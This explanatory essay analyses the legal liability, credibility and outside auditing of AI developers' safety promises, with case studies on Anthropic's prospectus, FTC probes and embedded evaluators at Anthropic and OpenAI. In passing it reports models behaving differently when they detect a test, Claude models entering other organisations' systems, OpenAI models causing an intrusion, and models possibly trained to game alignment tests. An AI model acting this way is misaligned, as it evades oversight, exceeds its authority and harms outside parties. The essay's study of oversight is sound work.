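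Insurance exclusions affect large and small companies differently. A large developer without insurance pays for accidents itself, so it has a strong reason to prevent them. A startup with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so a 1% chance of disaster costs it at most $100,000 on average. It has little financial reason to spend $2 million on a safeguard, even though the accident would cost other people $500 million. Compulsory insurance would give it more reason, but only if an insurer would sell it the cover.

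A company that overstates its safeguards to an insurer can also lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, leaving the manufacturer without that cover for a ransomware attack it had already suffered.

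## Liability for breaking a published safety promise

Travelers' complaint was about what the manufacturer International Control Services had told it, so it did not have to show that the company had run its network carelessly. Customers, investors and the state can make a similar complaint about an AI developer. Under consumer and securities law, a false statement about safety can be unlawful even if nobody was physically hurt.

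### What makes a statement deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

Suppose a developer says on its website that it tests its models every three months for the ability to help make a biological weapon, but it has stopped. The statement is a representation, and it is likely to mislead because a reasonable reader would think the tests were continuing. It is material if it is likely to affect customers' decisions, such as whether to buy the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

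Materiality is the hardest element to prove for a promise about catastrophic risk. A student who uses a chatbot for homework might keep paying for it after learning about the missed tests, but a hospital that chose a model because of its medical safety tests might not. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company can try to prove otherwise.

A company deceives people if it publishes a safety promise it never intended to keep, or if it leaves the promise on its website after deciding not to keep it. Breaking a promise does not make the original promise a lie.

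Most states have similar laws. Florida is using its law against OpenAI, alleging that the company launched ChatGPT deceptively while ignoring safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). California's SB 53 also specifically bans false statements about catastrophic risk.

These laws can cover safety claims that a company makes outside its advertisements. Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court held that these statements were commercial speech, which the state can penalize if it is misleading. The case settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. California voters later limited private suits of this kind to people who have lost money or property, but the limit doesn't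 apply to the attorney general.

### Facebook's order and its $5 billion penalty

Facebook told users they could restrict who saw their information, although no general federal privacy law required it to let them hide their friend lists. In December 2009 it changed its site and made some of that information public, including friend lists. It also claimed to have checked the security of apps in a "Verified Apps" programme when, according to the FTC, it had not.

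The FTC accused Facebook of deception in 2011, and the two sides settled. The final order, from August 2012, banned Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years. The order imposed no fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5.

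Breaking the FTC's order carried a fine. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had misled users about how much data it gave to the apps their friends used. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a disclosure about this sharing from its main privacy page but continued to share the data. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue.

Facebook wrote its original privacy promises and could have avoided the FTC's 2012 order by keeping them. Under the order, it could no longer freely change its privacy practices or decide for itself what happened if it broke a promise. An AI developer that loses a first deception case could expect a similar order, which might require specific tests. Violating that order could cost the developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

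### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, a day after OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating both companies. The FTC had issued subpoenas by mid-October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) both connect the subpoenas to the companies' recent safety incidents. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

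The FTC can use a subpoena to compare what a company said with what it knew, though a subpoena is not a finding of deception. FKKS's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes an earlier demand to OpenAI that covered all of the company's public statements about its products' limitations and risks.

The FTC has more experience with exaggerated claims about what AI can do than with broken safety promises. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes one example, the Growth Cave case. Customers can often tell when a product doesn't work as advertised, but they can't tell when a developer has skipped a safety test, so the FTC would depend more on whistleblowers, auditors and subpoenas to enforce safety promises.

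In July the FTC also proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their models' answers in ways users wouldn't expect. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026), the policy concerns the "suppression of accuracy", not safety testing. But it could affect safeguards that change what a model tells people. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC frames AI output steering as a potential Section 5 risk* (2026) notes that a disclosure would have to be prominent enough to correct any contrary impression from a product's marketing or design. A developer that advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers therefore couldn't rely on a warning deep in its safety framework.

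### Vague optimism and specific facts

Investors can sue over false statements too. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that a company made a materially misleading statement intentionally or recklessly, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Much of the dispute is usually about whether the statement was specific enough for a reasonable investor to rely on.

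In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a shareholder lawsuit because it found the company's statements too generic to rely on. Cigna, a health insurer, had said that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the law and that its employees should act with integrity. Shareholders sued over these statements after federal regulators barred Cigna in 2016 from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures, and its shares fell. The court found the statements too generic partly because Cigna had made them alongside warnings that the rules were complex and changing.

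The Massey Energy litigation involved more specific claims. An explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers in April 2010. Massey had told investors that its safety record was better than the industry average, and had published its rate of injuries that caused lost working time. Shareholders sued over the fall in Massey's share price, separately from the miners' families, alleging that the company had understated this rate and hidden serious violations. In 2012 a federal judge let the shareholders' case proceed, and the company that had bought Massey later settled it for $265 million. The settlement shows how much a specific safety claim can cost a company, though it doesn't prove that the figures were false.

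### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's safety statements became more legally risky when it sold shares to the public. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, and its registration statement took effect on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable for a material falsehood in that document even if the mistake was honest, and investors usually don't have to prove they read it.

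Suppose a false safety claim came to light and the shares fell 10% below the offering price. The loss would be $8.30 a share, or as much as $8.1 billion if everyone who bought in the offering still held their shares. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

The most specific safety claim is in the founders' letter. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes its statement that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." A court could check when the model was ready, why the company waited, and what the delay cost. If internal emails showed that Anthropic had been waiting for more computing power instead, the letter would be misleading. Calling the safeguards "satisfactory" is an opinion, but under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision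 (2015), even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis.

Anthropic also spends about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks. These warnings help protect it only if they accurately describe what has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $100 million to settle charges that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew someone already had.

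Some of Anthropic's warnings avoid this problem. According to Gadinis, it discloses that its models *have* behaved differently when they detected a test. Other warnings describe only what might happen. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one that Anthropic's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline". If the company's own researchers had already found a decline, "may" would be misleading. The filing also warns that misaligned behaviour could result in models operating outside Anthropic's controls. Claude models had already done so in the four incidents in which they entered other organisations' systems. But Anthropic had disclosed those incidents months earlier, and section 11 doesn't let investors recover over a falsehood they knew about when they bought.

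Critics disagree about how candid Anthropic's S-1 filing is. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, thinks the legal duty to tell the truth made Anthropic's acknowledgment of existential danger inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Playing down the danger increases Anthropic's legal risk, but promising little about future safety spending reduces it, especially since the statutory protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

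The warnings also make it legally safer for Anthropic to keep its promises. It told investors that the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. A shareholder who loses money because Anthropic delays a model will find it hard to argue that the company hid its priorities.

### Who can enforce a founding promise

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman in federal court in August 2024 to enforce a much older promise. He alleged that they had accepted about $38 million in donations between 2015 and 2017 and then broken their promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He asked for more than $130 billion and an order returning OpenAI to nonprofit status.

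Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late. Faegre Drinker reports that he testified he had not learned until 2022 that OpenAI was operating for profit. Other evidence showed that he had supported a for-profit structure in 2017 and that OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that the statute of limitations barred every claim. The judge dismissed all of them with prejudice, so Musk can't bring them again unless he wins the appeal he has promised.

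Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had made a binding promise, broken it, or misled Musk. The result therefore leaves open whether founding promises are enforceable and whether OpenAI kept this one, but it does show that someone who relies on a promise can't safely wait to see how far the company will depart from it.

Most members of the public have even less power than a donor. State attorneys general supervise charities, and two of them used that authority to obtain the agreements on OpenAI's restructuring. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law those people can't sue if it fails to. Shareholders can, if together they own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. At the offering price, $2 million worth was about 24,100 Anthropic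 shares. But courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, and shareholders may not want to sue for more safety if it means less profit.

### Three promises compared

The same developer could describe its approach to safety in three ways:

| Statement | What would make it false or misleading | Legal exposure | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Almost nothing that a court could test | Low | Almost none |
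| "We test every model before release" | Releasing one untested model | High | Substantial, if outsiders know what the tests are |
| "We will pause if safeguards are not ready" | Never intending to pause, or secretly deciding not to | Moderate, because intent is hard to prove | Potentially the greatest, but small if only the company decides what "ready" means |

A company that ignored safety completely could still claim to take it seriously, so the claim gives the public almost no information. The claim is riskier for the company when it appears beside specific figures, as in Massey's case, because readers may take it as a summary of those figures.

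The second statement is risky mainly because of the word "every". If the company releases 20 models in a year and tests 19, the statement is false even though the company's record is good. It could instead say, "We tested our three most capable models this year for help with biological weapons, and here are the results." This is more informative, and it is less risky because the company can check it before publishing. Sweeping claims usually increase a company's exposure, but being specific doesn't always do so.

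The promise to pause would matter most in an emergency, but a company that alone judges its safeguards can easily defend itself. A plaintiff would have to show that the company didn't believe its own judgment or hid important facts about it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed that even a detailed safety framework can leave a lot open to interpretation. The promise would be more valuable and easier to enforce if it named an outside party to judge the safeguards.

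### When the company changed its promise

A company's risk of liability also depends on when it changes its promise and whether it tells anyone. Suppose a developer publishes "We test every model before release" in January and releases an untested model in June.

| What the company does with the promise | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Withdraws it in March and announces the change | Little exposure over the June release |
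| Deletes it in March without telling anyone | The website is accurate in June, but earlier customers may still believe the promise |
| Withdraws it in July and announces the change | The promise was false from June to July, and the announcement doesn't cure that |
| Deletes it in July without telling anyone | The same false statement, plus evidence of an attempt to hide it |
| Never changes it | The statement stays false and misleads more people each month |

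If the company was already releasing untested models in January, the promise was false from the start, and revising it later would not change that.

The FTC treated an unannounced change to a privacy policy as a violation in its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised customers that it would not share their personal information and would tell them about material changes to the policy. It rented the information out, then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones. The company gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and accepted an order restricting its future conduct.

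By this standard, Anthropic took little legal risk when it openly withdrew its pause promise. The many unannounced changes Zhu found in developers' frameworks are riskier, although readers can discover them by comparing public versions.

An investor who bought shares before a company made a false statement can't claim to have bought them because of it. Section 11 requires the registration statement to be true when it takes effect, so abandoning a safety practice in 2027 would not by itself make Anthropic's 2026 prospectus false.

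### Does liability discourage useful promises?

Liability could lead careful companies to replace useful promises with vague ones. Courts may dismiss a lawsuit over a vague statement, as in *Cigna*, while a specific statement can lead to years of litigation. The prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, shows how little a company can promise. Gadinis notes that it describes Grok's "Spicy" mode as intended to give users "greater flexibility and control". That description is hard to disprove, but it doesn't help anyone worried about safety.

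Without liability, a careless company can make the same promise as a careful one. Suppose a promise to test every model brings in $10 million of business. The careful company has a 2% chance of breaking the promise, and the careless one has a 50% chance. Half of all breaches lead to a penalty.

| Penalty | Expected penalty for the careful company | Expected penalty for the careless company | Who makes the promise |
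|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $250,000 | Both |
| $100 million | $1 million | $25 million | Only the careful company |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $1.25 billion | Neither |

With these invented numbers, customers can tell the companies apart only if the penalty is between $40 million and $1 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty is too low, and a penalty the size of Facebook's is so high that neither company would publish a safety promise.

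Excusing honest mistakes makes a careful company more willing to publish a safety promise. If the law excused nine out of ten of the careful company's breaches but none of the careless company's, the careful company would still make the promise when the penalty was $5 billion. Rule 10b-5 does something like this by requiring intent or recklessness. Section 11 requires neither, so it is more likely to discourage promises in a prospectus.

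Uneven enforcement narrows the useful range of penalties. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it could face enforcement that similar rivals might not. Lansing quotes its complaint that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinize it more closely than "less transparent competitors". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the problem is plausible. In the example, if the careful company disclosed every breach and always paid, while the careless one hid its breaches and paid for only one in ten, the useful range would shrink to between $200 million and $500 million. Mandatory audits would widen it again by making breaches harder for the careless company to hide.

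## How the timing of commitments affects trust

A legal penalty makes a promise easier to believe because the company has something to lose by breaking it. Most safety promises carry little or no penalty, so people have to judge them in other ways, such as by what the company gives up to make or keep them. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling, employers can't see how able applicants are, but they can learn something from a degree as long as less able people find it harder to earn one. Similarly, outsiders learn something from a safety promise only if a careless company would find it harder to make or keep than a careful one would.

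### What different commitments reveal

Outsiders learn little about a company from its decision to publish a safety framework, because a careless company can copy a careful one's document in a few weeks. They could learn more in September 2023, when Anthropic published its framework and had no other company's to copy. Other developers have since published similar ones, so outsiders now learn more from what a framework contains and whether the company follows it.

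Any company that delays releasing a finished model loses revenue. A careful company also values the extra safety, so it will accept some delays that a careless company would find too expensive. But outsiders often can't tell why a company delayed. For example, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to interpret because the model's faults would also have put off customers.

Admitting an outside inspector can reveal the most about a company, because a company with more to hide risks more by doing so. Suppose a company gains 10 from a reputation for care, loses 2 by hosting an inspector, and would lose another 40 if a serious lapse became public. A company with nothing to hide gains 8 overall by letting the inspector in. A company hiding a lapse gains only if the chance of exposure is below 20%, because at 20% the expected loss from exposure is 8, which cancels the gain.

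If the inspector has a 60% chance of finding the lapse and can always publish it, the careless company expects to lose 24 from exposure and refuses the inspection. If the company can keep three quarters of such findings out of the public report, the chance of exposure falls to 15% and the expected loss to 6. The careless company now lets the inspector in too, and the public can no longer tell the two companies apart.

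A safety commitment is weaker evidence that a company is careful when it is made under pressure, because pressure gives careless companies a reason to act like careful ones. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and that before any scandal 60% of the careful companies and 10% of the careless ones would admit an inspector. About 86% of the companies that admit one would then be careful. If 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would agree after a scandal, that share would fall to 54%. Refusal, however, would become stronger evidence of carelessness, as the share of refusing companies that are careful would fall from 31% to 20%.

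These numbers are invented, but they can help interpret the promises of autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators ongoing access after the Hugging Face intrusion, when refusing would have looked bad. Anthropic's earlier cooperation is better evidence of its intentions than this offer. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and obtained further nonpublic evidence from the company.

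### Experiments on hypocrisy

An early promise can also make later misconduct look worse. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz tested this in *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009) using a fictional electronics retailer. Everyone read the company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Those who read the statement first judged the company more hypocritical than those who read about the conduct first. Perceived hypocrisy lowered people's opinion of the company.

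A later experiment in the same paper tested a remedy called inoculation, in which people receive a mild warning about a criticism before they encounter it. This made the company seem less hypocritical, whether its statement came before or after the conduct. An AI developer could do something similar by stating the circumstances in which it might not keep a promise when it makes that promise. Anthropic could have done this with its 2023 promise to pause.

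OpenAI's recent experience fits the main result. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced two months later was narrower, and much of the criticism compared it with his promise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. Without the September promise, critics would have had less to compare the programme with.

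All participants in the hypocrisy experiments read about a company that fell short. The results therefore show how much an early promise hurts a company that breaks it, but not how much trust a company earns by keeping one.

### Experiments on disclosing bad news first

Lawyers have long advised their clients to reveal damaging facts before the other side does, which psychologists call "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested the tactic in two simulated trials. In the first, 257 college students followed a criminal case in which damaging evidence about the defendant was absent, came only from the prosecutor, or came from the defence lawyer and then the prosecutor. In the second, 148 students heard a civil negligence case with similar variations. In both, the evidence did less damage when the side it hurt raised it first, apparently because jurors found that side more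 credible.

Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found a similar effect for companies. People rated a company as more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when they first heard about it from someone else, and those who found the company more credible thought the crisis was less severe.

The benefit may disappear if critics call the disclosure a tactic. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that stealing thunder, or revealing damaging information before an opponent does, stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that it was a tactic. Many critics of AI companies make similar accusations. Some treat developers' warnings about their own models as advertisements for the models' power, as Pranav Dixit did when OpenAI asked for stricter rules.

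The two kinds of research concern different statements, which is why they seem to disagree about whether a company should speak early. An early promise gives people a standard for judging later conduct, while an early admission gives them a reason to believe the company. A company can do both. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its tests three days late. The delay counted as a breach only because Anthropic had made an earlier promise, but the company also got credit for disclosing it.

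Neither result applies straightforwardly to AI companies. The participants usually read a single short account of an unfamiliar or invented organization, while people who follow AI companies have seen years of promises, revisions and incidents, and hear about a company's bad news repeatedly. OpenAI could not be the first to disclose the July intrusion because Hugging Face had already announced it, though OpenAI did reveal that its own models were responsible. The experiments suggest that disclosing first would have helped OpenAI's credibility, but they can't show whether the benefit would have lasted through the later lawsuits.

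### Surveys of trust in AI companies

Americans have little trust in companies to handle AI responsibly, though one measure of that trust has risen. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the 1,013 AI experts Pew surveyed separately. Pew also found that 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so people who distrust companies don't necessarily prefer the government.

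In May 2025, 31% of about 3,000 adults surveyed by Gallup and Bentley University said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. The rise came after the first White House pledge and the first safety frameworks, but many more people started using chatbots in those years, and familiarity alone could explain it. The question also covers every business that uses AI, and most of them have never published a safety framework.

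A 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute covered self-regulation more directly, and 82% of the American voters surveyed said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. The institute is an advocacy group that favours regulation, so it has an interest in that answer, but Pew's results are consistent with it.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of timing. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same safeguard to everyone, then tell a random half that the company adopted it before an incident and the other half that it did so afterwards. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments used a fairly similar method, but they varied how much companies did voluntarily rather than when they did it.

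### How different audiences read a commitment

The public mostly hears about safety work through short news reports. In November, AP (2026) reported that, according to an independent group, Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The group, METR, had reached a more careful conclusion. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought the doubling in speed was likely, and that they were describing improvement on well-specified tasks. A company that makes a precise commitment can expect much of the public to hear a similarly shortened version.

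Business customers have more reason to read the original. A hospital that buys a model needs to know whether the developer tests it for dangerous medical advice, and a framework about biological weapons won't cover that. The hospital can also ask for a contractual promise, and if it gets one, it has less need to trust the developer's public promise.

Employees can compare a promise with what happens inside the company, so their disappointment is more informative than the public's. OpenAI fired three safety employees in autumn 2026, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him calling Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise".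 People who have been fired may judge their former employer harshly, but one of OpenAI's assessors also says it does not have employee-like access.

Regulators who can demand a company's documents do not have to trust it, but they can still judge it by its commitments. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that regulators and courts often refer to voluntary standards when they decide whether conduct was reasonable. The organization promotes industry self-regulation, so it has an interest in such standards mattering. A regulator may therefore treat a company's promise as a minimum, even if the company sees it as a sign of goodwill.

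Rivals read a company's commitments to decide whether to match them, as Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators. They also look for technical information, which limits what a company will publish to reassure everyone else. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment, it said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

### METR at Anthropic

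When a company uses an outside assessor, people have to rely on the assessor's word instead of the company's, and they need to know what the company let the assessor see and publish. The Joint Commitment requires its signers to hire an independent auditor or evaluator but lets them set most of the terms for access and publication, and Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen quite different terms.

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR staff into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. The company compares METR to the examiners bank regulators place inside large banks.

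According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It is working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk.

The arrangement has already given the public information that Anthropic had left out. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers in that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement accurately reflected Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed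 how close that estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Unlike in the inspector example, where a careless company benefits from keeping bad findings secret, METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and say that the redactions were important. But the public can't check those conclusions without the redacted evidence.

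The writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be.

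METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic, which is good evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it. But a few critical reports can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major release. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic, unlike a bank with its examiner, can ask METR to leave.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

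The most detailed terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to assess a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past tests. OpenAI approved the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though it will give its complete findings to the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

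This restriction matters a great deal after July 2026, because the Hugging Face intrusion happened during an internal test. If Transluce finds a serious fault in an unreleased model, the committee will hear about it, but Transluce won't tell the public.

Apollo has six assessors at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would therefore probably go elsewhere. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

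In early December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the change may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as reassurance.

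| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Proposed standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Undecided |
| Who pays | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Undecided; member companies would pay on the FINRA model |
| What it sees | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor | Models before release |
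| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories | OpenAI can seek redactions and time before publication | Undecided |
| What follows a bad finding | Publication; no duty to change or withhold a model | Publication within limits; the board's safety committee sees Transluce's full findings | Undecided; fines or expulsion on the FINRA model |

METR also discloses on its website that several AI companies, including both of these, have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Public funding would make it easier for an assessor to criticize a company, though the company could still control the assessor's access.

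Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles let it request time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. But if an assessor finds that the company skipped its own tests, attackers can't exploit that finding, so a delay mainly protects the company's reputation.

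### What follows a bad finding

Unfavorable reviews of Anthropic have so far led to changes in what the company writes. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. In November, five days after METR published its doubts about the early warning threshold, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for highly capable models. METR may have influenced this, but Anthropic gave other reasons.

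Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. None of the published terms requires Anthropic or OpenAI to stop work because of an assessor's findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so sending the committee Transluce's complete findings could matter more than publishing them, provided the committee acts on them.

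Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that training may just have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. If she is right, a clean assessment is weak evidence of safety even when the assessor is independent and saw everything. Redactions would also do more harm, because other researchers can't check a method for mistakes without seeing the evidence.

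One argument for an industry standards body is that it could establish common methods. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who compared the proposed body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, but it can fine or expel them, and a broker generally can't do business with the public without belonging to it.

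Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. A rival would have little reason to hide faults but some reason to exaggerate them, and companies would be reluctant to show a competitor an unreleased model.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She also wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix what the testers find. FINRA can impose such duties because it has legal backing and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. If AI companies copied FINRA's structure without that backing, a developer that failed a test could leave the organisation and release the model anyway. The result would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme than to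 the nuclear industry's INPO.
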